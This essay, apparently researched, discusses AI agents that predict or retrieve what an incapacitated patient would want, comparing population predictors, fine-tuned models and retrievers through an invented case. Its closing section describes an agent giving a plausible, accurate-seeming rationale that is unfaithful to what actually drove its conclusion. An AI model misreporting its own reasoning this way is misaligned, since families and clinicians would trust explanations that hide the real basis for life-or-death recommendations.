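# Explaining an AI agent's reading of a person's values to family, clinicians and others in care

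## Who is affected by an agent that interprets a person's values, and what do they need to know?

Some AI agents learn what a person values and then state what that person would want when a decision about their care comes up. The person may talk to the agent for months or years, and the agent may also draw on letters, messages and medical records. Its statements matter most once the person can no longer speak for themselves. Relatives, doctors, care staff and occasionally an ethics committee then have to decide how much weight to give the agent's account of the person's values, though most of them had no part in setting it up.

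### Deciding for someone who cannot decide

Medicine's existing ways of handling this situation start from capacity, the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice. Clinicians judge capacity separately for each decision, since a man with moderate dementia may be able to say who should visit him but unable to choose between two operations. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack capacity when key medical decisions arise, with averages of 40 to 45% among psychiatric inpatients. The loss may last a few days, as with delirium, or be permanent, as with advanced dementia.

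A surrogate, usually a close relative and sometimes someone the person appointed in advance, then decides or helps to decide. In many parts of the world, the surrogate should use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the person would have decided rather than simply following their own preferences. *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, a paper mostly about children that also sets out the adult case, divides this standard into a hypothetical question of fact and an ethical claim. The question is what the person would choose in these circumstances if they had capacity, and the claim is that the right decision is the one that matches the answer. An agent can supply evidence only on the factual question, so people must still decide whether to act on the answer.

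If nobody knows enough to say what the person would have chosen, the surrogate decides based on the person's best interests, meaning what is best for them overall, with any wishes they have as one consideration.

Advance care planning is meant to spare others from guessing what a person would want. While people still have capacity, they discuss their values and goals with family and professionals and record their wishes, often in an advance directive (a written document that gives instructions, names a surrogate, or both). Funer and Hempeler give priority to wishes the person expressed, then to presumed wishes, which others infer from the person's values and past choices, and finally to the person's best interests. They rank expressed wishes first partly because these are better evidence than presumed ones. Following the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, they also argue that writing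 a directive is an act of self-determination. Similarly, a signed will determines who inherits a house, while even a very good prediction of what someone would have signed does not. However, many people never take part in advance care planning, and existing directives are often too vague for the decision at hand.

All this matters more because medicine often has no right answer, as Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. When one option offers a longer life and another a better one, the choice depends on how this patient would weigh the two.

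### How well relatives know the answer

Researchers test surrogates by giving a person hypothetical scenarios, asking the surrogate to predict the person's replies, and counting the matches. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), the systematic review usually cited, covers 16 studies, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired responses. Surrogates predicted correctly 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had already talked about treatment.

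Newer figures are similar. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, gathered studies published up to the start of 2023 and found that surrogates had a median accuracy of 71%, with half of the studies between 64% and 75%. The extremes were 33% and 100%, both from a very small trial. Surrogates seem to be less accurate about stroke. In one study of 235 pairs, they were right 71% of the time about severe dementia and 36% of the time about stroke. Another study, of 60 pairs, also found 36% accuracy for severe stroke and coma.

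It seems unclear whether discussing a person's wishes helps others predict them. Clayton and colleagues count five papers in which some form of planning or discussion was associated with better predictions. In one of them, with 300 pairs, detailed conversation about end-of-life care raised the odds of a correct prediction by a factor of 1.89. Other studies in the same collection found no such gain. According to *I Wish I Knew*, a paper on what older adults know of their partners' wishes, surrogates who have had the conversation are less likely to answer "I don't know" but may be no more likely to be right. The question matters here because an agent that interviews people about their values depends on conversation yielding something usable.

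*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates do no better than chance at predicting patients' wishes, which is hard to square with 68% accuracy if the choice is between accepting and refusing a treatment. The paper makes a better point when it says that most people's wishes about the end of life stay stable, but about 30% of patients change theirs in ways that nobody could have predicted. Rebecca Weintraub Brendel, who directs Harvard Medical School's Center for Bioethics, describes such changes in the Harvard Gazette's *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* She says that some people who said they would never want to live in a certain state report, a year after a devastating injury, a better quality of life than before it. She is doubtful about using language models to work out what somebody would have wanted.

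Surrogates also bring their own preferences into the decision. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) summarises a survey experiment by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues, in which nearly 6,000 people read vignettes about an unconscious 85-year-old and said what the surrogate should choose. Those who wanted life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. Respondents favoured it in 39.8% of cases when the patient had normal cognition and in 21.5% when the patient had dementia. The gap persisted, at 18.6 percentage points, even when the patient had an advance directive requesting the treatment. Respondents were imagining a case and had no prognosis to go on, so the size of the effect in real decisions is unknown, though its direction is plausible.

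People are not very good at judging what another person values, which is a reason to look for help. But an agent that does only slightly better will still misread about three people in ten.

### What the agents do, and whether anyone uses them

An agent's work depends on the care setting. In hospital, a few questions arise suddenly, about ventilation, resuscitation or tube feeding. In a residential home, questions arise more slowly, such as whether to send a resident back to hospital with another chest infection or how she would like to spend her afternoons. In home care, the person may still have capacity, and the agent mostly listens and records. Everyday questions deserve more attention than they get. In one study that Clayton and colleagues include, surrogates underestimated how much people with dementia cared about who helped look after them, whether they were a burden, and whether they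 could take part in social activities.

Most of the literature concerns a narrower tool, the preference predictor, which estimates the treatment a patient would choose. The original proposal (P3) uses survey data about similar people, while its personalised successor (P4) uses the patient's own words and records, so tracing a prediction back to its source raises different problems for each. Neither seems to be in clinical use. In March 2025, Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues wrote in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that nobody had developed a working prototype for clinical practice. In October 2025, Belanger reported in the Ars Technica article *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?* that, according to experts who do or follow the research, no hospital had deployed an "AI surrogate". Belanger also described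 an AI researcher, Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad, who was taking the first steps towards a pilot at a medical facility in the United States.

As of April 2026, Earp and colleagues, who proposed the P4, were still working on their prototype and had not formally tested it. They cite a related system from another team, whose developers reported a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, roughly the same as human surrogates. As of October 2026, there appears to be no account of a hospital deployment. This is fairly good evidence that hospitals are not using such systems, but it reveals little about use at home, where anyone can discuss their wishes with a general-purpose chatbot and leave the transcript for their family to find.

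### The case of Mrs Lim

In an invented case, Mrs Lim, who is 79, used a care-planning agent for two years before a severe stroke took away her capacity to make decisions. Her family now faces the question of whether she should have a feeding tube, which would deliver liquid food to her stomach for months or years.

In March 2025 Mrs Lim told the agent that she would refuse a feeding tube "if I no longer know my family". In November 2025 she accepted the idea of a few weeks of tube feeding if recovery was expected. In January 2026 she wrote to her son, "do everything". Her son disagrees with her daughter, who is her appointed surrogate. The doctor had never met Mrs Lim before her stroke. The agent concludes that she would accept a short trial of tube feeding and decline a long-term tube.

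This reading is sensible, but it is still an interpretation. Mrs Lim's refusal in March depends on whether she still knows her family, which somebody has to judge. Her acceptance in November depends on her prognosis. The January message came last, but it has no condition and names no treatment. In the ranking that Funer and Hempeler use, her own statements may count as expressed wishes, at least where their conditions hold. The agent's conclusion belongs among the presumed wishes, which rank lower, so anyone who mistakes it for her own words will rank it too high.

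According to *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, most of the seriously ill patients in one study considered needing a breathing tube or a feeding tube to live as bad as death or worse. So an agent that knew only Mrs Lim's age and illness might well have predicted the same refusal. This is another reason her family would want to know whether the agent drew its conclusion from evidence about her or from what similar patients tend to want.

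### The people around the decision

Mrs Lim is the only person who has used the agent, and she can no longer correct it. If she could, she would probably ask whether it has understood her and whether anyone is still paying attention to her now. Earp and colleagues hold that those around an incapacitated patient should ask about her current attitudes, as far as she can express them, because these give clues to her earlier wishes and may also matter in themselves. If she pulls at the tube, she may be refusing it, or it may be hurting her.

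Mrs Lim's daughter first asks, "Is this what she said?" Somebody can answer fairly directly by showing her the March and November conversations. In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that when a patient has left relevant words, people can read them in their original context and don't need a model's simulation, and that when she has left none, the model will produce something plausible that tells them little about her. The argument is strong against a system that only returns a verdict. It has less force when the patient's words conflict, as Mrs Lim's do, because people who have read them must still decide how to interpret them.

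The daughter will also want to know whether she has to follow the prediction. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had experience deciding for someone else. Twenty-one liked the idea of a predictor, and the other five said they would not use one because they went by the patient's best interests. A major theme was that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some also worried that hospitals might use a predictor to deny expensive care, or that it might be biased against minority groups. An explanation that covers only the content of the prediction does not address these concerns.

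Doctors need to know whether they can rely on the agent, which depends partly on the role the hospital gives it. Funer and Hempeler describe three roles from the original P3 proposal: an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, and a strong default that can be overridden only for compelling reasons. A doctor needs much less from an aid to discussion than from a strong default. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025) stress in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI* that physicians also want to know how accepting or rejecting a system's output would look in a lawsuit. Doctors may be warier than their patients. Refolo and colleagues cite one survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents would want a predictor to play a part if they were incapacitated, and another in which German physicians voiced significant concerns. Doctors can't safely fall back on the medical record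 either, since *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which patients' stated preferences agreed with their documented care orders only 30.2% of the time.

Care staff rarely appear in this literature as readers of such a system's output, although they would carry out any decisions based on it. A nurse or care assistant on the evening shift needs to know what to do that night and whom to tell if it seems wrong. She may also have the best evidence on the March condition, since she sees whether Mrs Lim's face changes when her daughter walks in.

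Other relatives have a smaller formal say, or none. Mrs Lim's son will ask whether he can object and whether anybody took account of what she wrote to him. His disagreement deserves an answer, both to keep the peace and because a dispute is a reason to look at the evidence again. In a study of 202 pairs that Clayton and colleagues include, surrogates from families with little conflict predicted the patient's wishes more accurately, perhaps because quarrelling families know less about each other or talk less.

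Ethics committees and investigators are less directly involved in the person's care. A committee usually advises before a decision is made, and an investigator reviews it after a complaint or a death. Both will ask how the agent reached its conclusion from the evidence, and whether weighting the evidence differently would have reversed it. They have more time than the family but don't always understand the agent's reasoning better. Mansi and colleagues note that an injured party's lawyers may be unable to audit a system, or may get the raw audit data and be unable to interpret it.

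### Why an explanation written for the user does not serve them

During her two years with the agent, Mrs Lim could see when it misunderstood her and correct it. She knew which of her remarks she had thought through and which she had made on a bad day. A note that the agent had revised its view after the November conversation would have been enough explanation for her, because she remembered the conversation. Her daughter did not hear that conversation, does not know what the agent's view was before it, and cannot tell whether her mother read the revision or agreed with it.

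The daughter has not seen the agent fail either. People learn how far to trust a tool largely by watching it go wrong, and here they may never get the chance. Earp and colleagues list the obstacles to checking a prediction about an incapacitated patient. There may be no record of what she wanted, and she cannot confirm the prediction now. If treatment stops and she dies, she never will, and if she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before. Earp and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictors against human surrogates on people who still have capacity, using hypothetical scenarios. Such tests would give the doctor an average error rate, but the daughter still would not know whether the prediction for her mother was wrong.

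Refolo and colleagues describe surrogates deciding under heavy emotional strain and time pressure. Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* reports on David Wendler and Annette Rid's review of 40 studies, which found that at least a third of surrogates suffered from making these decisions, most often through stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had decided rightly. The most common source of relief was knowing which choice fitted the patient's preferences. An agent might offer some of that relief, provided the surrogate can understand its reasons in a few minutes and has grounds to believe them.

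Research on explanation has mostly focused on people other than relatives. Mansi and colleagues observe that developers tend to build explanations for decision makers, because companies have incentives to satisfy those customers and few to equip the people subject to the decisions. They propose attending to decision makers, the people subject to their decisions, and the lawyers who represent either group. Mrs Lim's son is in none of these groups, although he received the January message and may be the only person who knows what prompted it.

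## How does the agent reach a conclusion about what the person wants, and can it be traced?

How the agent reached its conclusion determines what anyone can tell Mrs Lim's son about it. The literature describes four main designs. A population predictor works from surveys of other people. A fine-tuned model learns from the person's own writing. A prompted model receives a description of the person's values and recommends a treatment. A retriever searches the person's writing and gives the relevant passages to the family. Researchers have tested some of these designs far more thoroughly than others. All four leave some record of how they produced their output, but that record does not always trace back to the person.

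### Predicting from people like her

Rid and Wendler's P3 would begin with a large voluntary survey. Participants would say which treatments they would want in a range of hypothetical situations and give details such as their age, gender and insurance status. An algorithm would learn which details go with which answers. When somebody lost capacity, staff could enter her details and get the choice that people like her tend to make, with a level of confidence.

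*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population predictor might show that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue. That is evidence about her only to the extent that she resembles them, and her family can't tell from the prediction whether she does.

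Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, reported the first proof of concept built with machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe to predict only whether a person would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data alone, another on the kind of data a hospital is likely to hold in its electronic records, and a third, "personalised" model on richer information about the individual's preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' own partners did, and accuracy reached 70.6%. To get this figure, the researchers divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, whose participants had played no part in the training. They repeated this until every part had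 served as the test.

This result is hard to compare with the 68% usually quoted for surrogates, though it looks slightly better. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes the 151 scenarios behind the surrogate figure, which covered various interventions, while the Swiss figure comes from a single question. The comparison with the participants' partners is fairer, since it concerns the same people and the same question. Accuracy on a yes-or-no question also depends on how evenly the answers are split. If 65% of a sample wanted resuscitation, a rule that answered yes for everybody would be right 65% of the time. The margin of 1.3 percentage points that Starke and colleagues report describes how much accuracy varied between rounds of testing, not how uncertain a prediction is for one patient.

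The survey answers may also rest on mistaken beliefs. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Meier, Vilpert and colleagues, 2023), a national survey of older adults in Switzerland, found that people who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. Even a perfectly accurate predictor would reproduce these preferences along with the mistake behind them.

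With a simple enough model, a relative could see which facts about her mother went in, how far each one moved the result, and who had answered the survey. But she could trace the result only as far as the respondents' answers, and might find no reason that her mother herself had. Some philosophers object to P3 because they think decisions for a formerly autonomous person should rest only on considerations that she took into account, or would have. The personalised Swiss model partly avoids this objection because some of its inputs concern the individual's own preferences, but it still relies on other people's answers to link those inputs to resuscitation.

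### Training a model on her own words

The P4 was a response to this objection. It would use a large language model, a program that calculates how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next in a given text. Developers train the model by adjusting its parameters, typically billions of numbers, on an enormous quantity of general text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more specific collection. As Earp and colleagues described it in 2024, developers would fine-tune the last few layers of the network on text by or about the patient, so that the model kept its general representation of language but produced output that reflected her.

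They list several kinds of material that developers could use:

- her emails, blog posts and social media activity, perhaps with past treatment decisions from her health records
- her answers, given while she had capacity, to questions about hypothetical treatments
- her choices in specially designed exercises, possibly in the form of a game, that force trade-offs between things she values
- answers from relatives and others close to her about what she would want

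The P4 could also start from a model already trained on population data instead of a general one. These choices affect what a relative could later trace. If the daughter's answers go into the model, she may get her own opinion back as if it were an independent prediction. If the base model is trained on population data, the P4's predictions will draw partly on that data, as the P3's do.

Earp and colleagues want the P4 to predict which treatments the patient would choose, how she would want others to make the decision (for example, how closely to involve her family), and how certain she was about both. They also propose giving some material more weight by training on it for more epochs, or passes through the data. Her answers to a medical questionnaire might get more passes than her shopping history.

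No one appears to have published an accuracy figure for a fine-tuned P4 on treatment decisions. In 2024 the case for it rested on analogies. Language models had predicted people's film ratings and survey answers, and a model fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings had given answers much like his own. Earp and colleagues admitted that it is a considerable leap from film ratings to life-or-death decisions.

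In April 2026 Earp and colleagues added a study in which scientists at Stanford and Google DeepMind used two-hour interviews to build simulations of 1,052 real people. The simulated agents answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. They matched the participants' answers about 85% as often as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later. This does not mean that 85% of the agents' answers were correct. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, an agent at 85% of that level would match 68% of them, which is the usual figure for surrogates. Later in the same paper, Earp and colleagues suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates manage, which treats the relative figure as the share of answers that were correct. Marchegiani does much the same when she writes that the agents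 were right 84% of the time. She correctly points out, however, that the researchers did not fine-tune these agents. They put each interview transcript into the model's prompt, so the study is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

It is also unclear what a P4 should predict. In their 2026 paper, Earp and colleagues accept that it should identify the treatment most consistent with a person's deeper values, even if she would have chosen otherwise. Their example is a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept her from agreeing to intravenous drugs. This seems reasonable, but the standard test compares predictions with the choices people make in hypothetical scenarios, including choices shaped by fear. A relative who hears that her mother "would have wanted this" would need to know whether somebody had discounted one of her mother's fears.

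Fine-tuning does worst on traceability. After training, the patient's messages remain only as small changes spread across the model's parameters, so there is no passage to read. Marchegiani concludes that nobody can at present reliably trace a P4's answer to a particular item in the patient's data. Some techniques estimate how much each training example influenced a given output, but they need a lot of computing power. Others work badly when the model has paraphrased its training text. A developer could learn something by retraining the model without one conversation and checking whether the answer changed, but this is slow, it tests only the removed conversation, and a family at the bedside could not do it.

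Critics of the P4 also note that small changes to a prompt, such as its politeness or choice of words, regularly alter a language model's output. Earp and colleagues accept this and call for systematic testing of prompts and training for the people who write them. Until then, Mrs Lim's doctor and her daughter might ask the same model what sounds like the same question and get different answers. A confident tone does not show that an answer is reliable, because these models produce confident prose whether or not the training data supports it. In 2024 Earp and colleagues suggested that a P4 might calculate and display its own degree of confidence. This could reduce over-reliance, but a relative would still not know what the confidence was based on.

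### Giving a ready-made model a description of her values

A simpler approach leaves the model unchanged. Someone collects the person's values in advance, through a questionnaire, an interview or a series of choices, and puts them into the prompt with the medical situation. The model then writes a recommendation.

In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan, Balch and colleagues tested a language model on 50 simulated patients who lacked capacity and faced an urgent decision. They created five value profiles for each patient, using numerical rankings, written questionnaires and free-text narratives. The model first identified the treatment under consideration, correctly in 44 of the 50 scenarios. It then recommended what to do. Three experts gave the recommendations an average of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's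 documented values. Scores were highest with short narratives, which is mildly encouraging for an agent that works from conversation. But the patients were invented, so none of them could say whether the model had understood their values.

Some developers collect choices instead of descriptions. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, an undated project description from NUS Medicine, the medical school in Singapore where Earp works, presents a language-model "co-pilot" that uses structured scenarios to learn how someone's priorities shift between situations. These priorities include longevity, comfort, independence and concern about being a burden on others. The system applies these priorities to new cases, shows which values drive each recommendation, and points out tensions between them. In an early prototype, participants and the system agreed 86.7% of the time, but the description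 does not give the number of participants or explain what counted as agreement. The result is impressive if people chose first and the system had to match them, but it may partly measure how persuasive the system is if they saw its recommendation and then agreed with it.

Learning a person's preferences from their choices calls for caution. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to predict choices between pairs of treatments that differed in expected survival, chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. The researchers generated 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. According to Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, earlier work suggests that such models predict average patient choices with about 70% accuracy when the preferences in the data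 are all alike, but it is unclear whether they can capture differences between individuals. A model that predicts only the average patient makes the same kind of prediction as the P3, even if it is given the personal data intended for the P4.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) tested whether language models could predict a respondent's moral choices about who should receive a transplant. Adding twenty of the respondent's other decisions to the prompt as examples brought little or no systematic improvement. But a small neural network, fitted to the same examples separately for each respondent, predicted 82.4% of decisions correctly in the strict version of the task and 76.1% in a version that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore held enough information about the individual to predict most decisions, but the language models made little use of it. Allocating kidneys between strangers is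 very different from choosing treatment for oneself, and a two-hour interview provides far more information than twenty choices. Still, a family should not assume that a model has used a person's values just because they were in its prompt.

The profile is the traceable part of this design, since Mrs Lim's daughter could read every word of it and say what was missing. The step from the profile to the recommendation is harder to see, but anyone with access to the agent can test it by changing the profile and asking again. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) describes an experiment of this type, in which four models receive a clinical case with no stated preferences, and then the same case with one statement added about what the patient values, such as quality of life over length of life. The twelve statements cover both ends of six dimensions. Each model returns a recommendation, a score from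 1 to 5 for how aggressive the treatment is, and an indication of whether the patient's values influenced the recommendation. A hospital could similarly remove the March refusal from Mrs Lim's profile and see whether the conclusion changed. This comparison would be better evidence than the model's own account of what influenced it, which may be inaccurate.

### Finding what she said

Marchegiani's alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, would find what the patient has written without predicting what the patient wants. A clinician types a question, such as whether the patient would want to stay alive with severe brain damage and very little chance of recovery. The system searches the patient's messages, emails and posts and returns the relevant passages word for word, under headings for and against treatment. Each passage has its date, its source and a link to the original. The family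 and the clinicians decide what the passages, taken together, show about the patient's wishes.

The search would use a technique called vector search. Before anybody asks a question, a model converts each passage into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages about similar things get similar vectors. The system stores these with the details of where each passage came from. When a question arrives, the same model converts it into a vector too, and the system measures how close the question lies to the stored passages. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a passage vector p, it is

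cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

where q · p is the sum of the products of matching entries and |q| and |p| are the lengths of the vectors. A value near 1 means that the two point in almost the same direction, and a value near 0 that they have little in common. The system returns the passages with the highest values. This allows a remark about "being fed through a pipe" to answer a question about artificial nutrition, although the two share no words.

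However, two remarks can be about the same subject and express opposite attitudes. "I would never have a feeding tube" and "I would be glad of a feeding tube" may score almost equally against a question about feeding tubes. Something other than the search has to put them under opposite headings. In Marchegiani's proposal this would presumably be a language model, since she describes combining language models with vector search. A remark can also matter a great deal without resembling the question. Mrs Lim's "do everything" does not mention food, a tube or a stroke, so it could easily fall below the cut-off.

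There are no test results for the retriever. Its accuracy would be measured differently, by the share of relevant passages it finds and the share of returned passages that are relevant. Missed passages are the greater worry, since a family can dismiss an irrelevant quotation but can't notice a missing one. Marchegiani accepts that the search will sometimes miss passages and suggests warning users. The family can trace a conclusion back to the person's own words, but doing so exposes private messages, including other people's.

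### Is a generated answer unnecessary or misleading?

Marchegiani argues that retrieval is easier to trace, and also that a prediction is either unnecessary or unhelpful. In her view, a personalised predictor (P4) should come as close as possible to what the patient would have chosen, and it should rest on evidence of the patient's own beliefs and values, because otherwise it has no advantage over the P3. She argues that it can do both only if the patient's data contains something relevant. Even then, the prediction is worse than the evidence itself, because fine-tuning discards who the patient was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. If the data contains nothing relevant, the model relies on patterns in its general training text. A P3 is openly statistical, whereas a P4's answer is labelled "personalised" even when nothing personal supports it, and imitating the patient's voice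 makes the answer seem more personal still.

Marchegiani's example is Alice, who is unconscious and brain-damaged after a car crash. She might survive on life support, but completely paralysed, and she has left no advance directive. Marchegiani considers three versions of what Alice's data might contain.

Suppose that about a month before the crash, Alice wrote to a close friend that she could think of nothing worse than paralysis, severe brain damage and dependence on a machine. The message was part of a long exchange about a right-to-die case in the news. A P4 predicts that she would not want life support. The prediction is correct, but her family would learn more from the message, because they could see how recent and how considered it was.

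Now suppose she never wrote anything about medical care, religion or dying. The P4 outputs that she wants to stay on life support, and this answer looks as authoritative as the earlier one. Her family cannot see that it came from the general training text.

In the last version, which Marchegiani considers the most realistic, the evidence conflicts. For most of her life Alice belonged to a church that teaches that withdrawing life support from paralysed people is a sin, and she often said so to her family and in public. Recently she confided to a friend that she was having doubts about her faith and was rethinking the question, but she kept repeating the old view to her family because she feared their judgement. A fine-tuned model tends to reproduce whatever appears most often in its training data, so Marchegiani expects it to answer that Alice would want life support. Training for extra epochs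 on the important material would not help, because Alice expressed both views in private conversations at around the same time. The retriever would show both sets of statements, and the family would have to notice that the doubts were recent and confided to a friend.

Earp and colleagues, who defend the P4, address a similar worry in their 2026 paper, which was accepted in February, before Marchegiani's appeared, and so is not a reply to her. The worry is that a fine-tuned model may fall back on the view most common in its general training data. They regard this as a technical problem. They argue that how strongly the model reflects the patient depends on choices such as how many layers developers update and for how many epochs, and that anything more is speculation without tests. This is a fair answer to Marchegiani's prediction about Alice's church, since nobody has tested the system she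 describes. It is a much weaker answer when Alice left nothing, because however well a P4 performs on average, her family still can't tell whether this particular answer came from Alice or from the base model.

In 2024 Earp and colleagues also warned against holding a P4 to a higher standard than a family member. They argued that if a son correctly reports that his mother wanted no ventilator, people are unlikely to reject his report because he can't give her reasons, so a P4 shouldn't have to give them either. Most clinicians would probably accept this point about reasons. But the son's report can be checked in ways that a fine-tuned model's prediction can't, because he can say when she told him and who else was in the room, and a doctor can ask his sister whether she remembers it the same way.

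Marchegiani's argument is weaker on what counts as relevant evidence. She includes reflections on risk and the religious or cultural values that shape medical choices, as well as direct statements about treatment. Many people leave something relevant by that definition, but it may not settle the matter. A woman may have written nothing about feeding tubes and a great deal about her own mother's years in a nursing home, and somebody must still infer from those remarks whether she would want a tube. A model's prediction is unnecessary only if the family makes that inference at least as well as the model would. Researchers could test this by asking surrogates to predict a relative's choices, with and without retrieved statements to read, and comparing both results with a predictor's. Nobody appears to have done so. *Patient preference predictors revisited* (2025) criticises a race towards ever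 more complex models, driven by the assumption that more data and better methods will bring predictions closer to what patients want. The experiment would test that assumption too, since a plain search might help families as much as an elaborate simulation.

Retrieval also involves more interpretation than it seems. Marchegiani's sample output for Alice lists six items, three on each side. It lists her registration as an organ donor as a sign that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, although registration mainly concerns what happens after her death. It lists "My faith is a big part of who I am", from an email introducing herself to a new colleague, as a sign that she may have wanted treatment, which assumes something about what her faith teaches. In a group chat, she said her biggest fear was a coma in which she couldn't communicate, and asked her friends not to let it happen.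 The output counts this against treatment, but it could also be read as a plea for anything that might bring her round. Having three items on each side also makes the evidence look evenly balanced, but the count depends on how many items the system returned.

The retriever could repeat the error Marchegiani attributes to fine-tuning. If Alice wrote two hundred messages in line with her church's teaching and four that questioned it, a search that returns the ten closest passages might include none of the four. Designers could merge near-duplicates or search specifically for changes of mind, but they would then be making further judgements about what matters. The advantage of retrieval is that a relative can catch some of the mistakes, because she can open the link, read the whole conversation, and disagree with the heading.

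Designers can combine the two approaches by having an agent retrieve statements first and then write a conclusion that cites them, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation. Earp and colleagues describe something close to this in 2026, when they imagine a P4 explaining why a patient, John, would not want to be kept alive if he could not communicate with his family. The explanation cites an email of June 1990 in which John wrote to Jack about Jack's father, who could not communicate after a stroke. They call this a relevant reason, though not a decisive one. A model that was only fine-tuned could produce that explanation whether or not the email existed. An agent with retrieval could attach the email, and its designers could make it decline to answer when the search found nothing.

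This combination addresses most of Marchegiani's complaints about lost context and invented answers. Her objection that a single answer hides a conflict still applies if the agent shows only the passages that support its conclusion. Attaching a passage also does not prove that the explanation is faithful, meaning that the passage led the agent to its conclusion.

### Mrs Lim's evidence under three designs

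Suppose that the hospital could run Mrs Lim's evidence through a population predictor, a fine-tuned model and a retriever.

| Evidence | Population predictor | Fine-tuned model | Retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex and diagnosis | The whole basis of the prediction | May affect the answer through the general training text | Not used |
| March 2025: no feeding tube "if I no longer know my family" | Not used | Dispersed among the parameters | Quoted, with date and link |
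| November 2025: a few weeks of tube feeding if recovery is expected | Not used | Dispersed among the parameters | Quoted, with date and link |
| January 2026: "do everything" | Not used | Dispersed among the parameters | Quoted if the search finds it |

The population predictor would probably predict refusal, given how badly most seriously ill patients in one study rated life with a feeding tube. It could distinguish a short trial from a permanent tube only if the survey asked about both. The family could inspect the survey and ask how many respondents were women in their late seventies who had had a severe stroke. The patient's son might object that she had told him to do everything. The doctor could only confirm that the prediction took no account of this or anything else she had said.

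The fine-tuned model might reach the same conclusion as Mrs Lim's agent, a short trial but no long-term tube. Her daughter would want to know whether the short trial came from the November conversation. It could equally have come from the general training text, since doctors often propose a time-limited trial when the outlook is uncertain. Her son's message would also be in the training data, but nothing would distinguish it from the rest. If Mrs Lim often told him to do everything he could, about his exams or a leaking roof, the phrase would be common in the data for reasons unrelated to her care. The family would see only a one-sentence conclusion, which they could accept or reject but couldn't trace to its source.

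The retriever would give them the most evidence but no conclusion. It would presumably list the March statement under the heading against a tube, although the statement's condition may not hold, and the November statement under the heading for one, although that depends on the prognosis. Her son could open the January message and see what he had written just before it. If he had been asking about a chest infection, "do everything" means something narrower than it does alone. The March and November statements are compatible, because the first is about life without recognising her family and the second is about a few weeks on the way to recovery, but the family would have to work that out for themselves.

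Mrs Lim's agent took that step. It combined two conditional statements into a view she never expressed in those words, and gave the January message little weight. Her daughter can use a retriever to check the quotations, but she can check how the agent combined the statements only if it also recorded how it interpreted each condition and why it discounted the message.

A check made while Mrs Lim still had capacity would have been more useful. Earp and colleagues report that the commentators Ballantyne and Style suggested a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to approve or correct while still able to. By the end of November 2025, the agent had both of Mrs Lim's statements about feeding tubes. If it had asked her then whether its interpretation was right, her daughter would now have her mother's answer to compare with the January message.

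## Does the agent's stated reasoning show what drove its conclusion?

Suppose Mrs Lim's agent tells her daughter that Mrs Lim would decline a long-term feeding tube, and gives as its reason that in March 2025 she said she would refuse one "if I no longer know my family". The daughter can open the March conversation and confirm the quotation, but she cannot tell from it whether the agent would have reached the same conclusion if her mother had never said those words.

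### Plausible, accurate and faithful

A rationale is plausible if it gives a sensible reader a good reason for the conclusion. It is accurate about the evidence if the person really said or did what it reports. It is faithful if the evidence it cites actually produced the conclusion. A rationale can have any of these properties without the others. If the agent had mistaken "do everything" for an instruction about strokes, relied on that reading and reported it, the rationale would be faithful but inaccurate. If the agent had quoted the March conversation correctly but based its conclusion on Mrs Lim's age, the rationale would be plausible and accurate but unfaithful. A relative is unlikely to notice this, because everything she can check is true.

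An explanation that leaves out a reason can mislead as much as one that gives a false reason. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have changed the result, but not that being a man would have changed it too.

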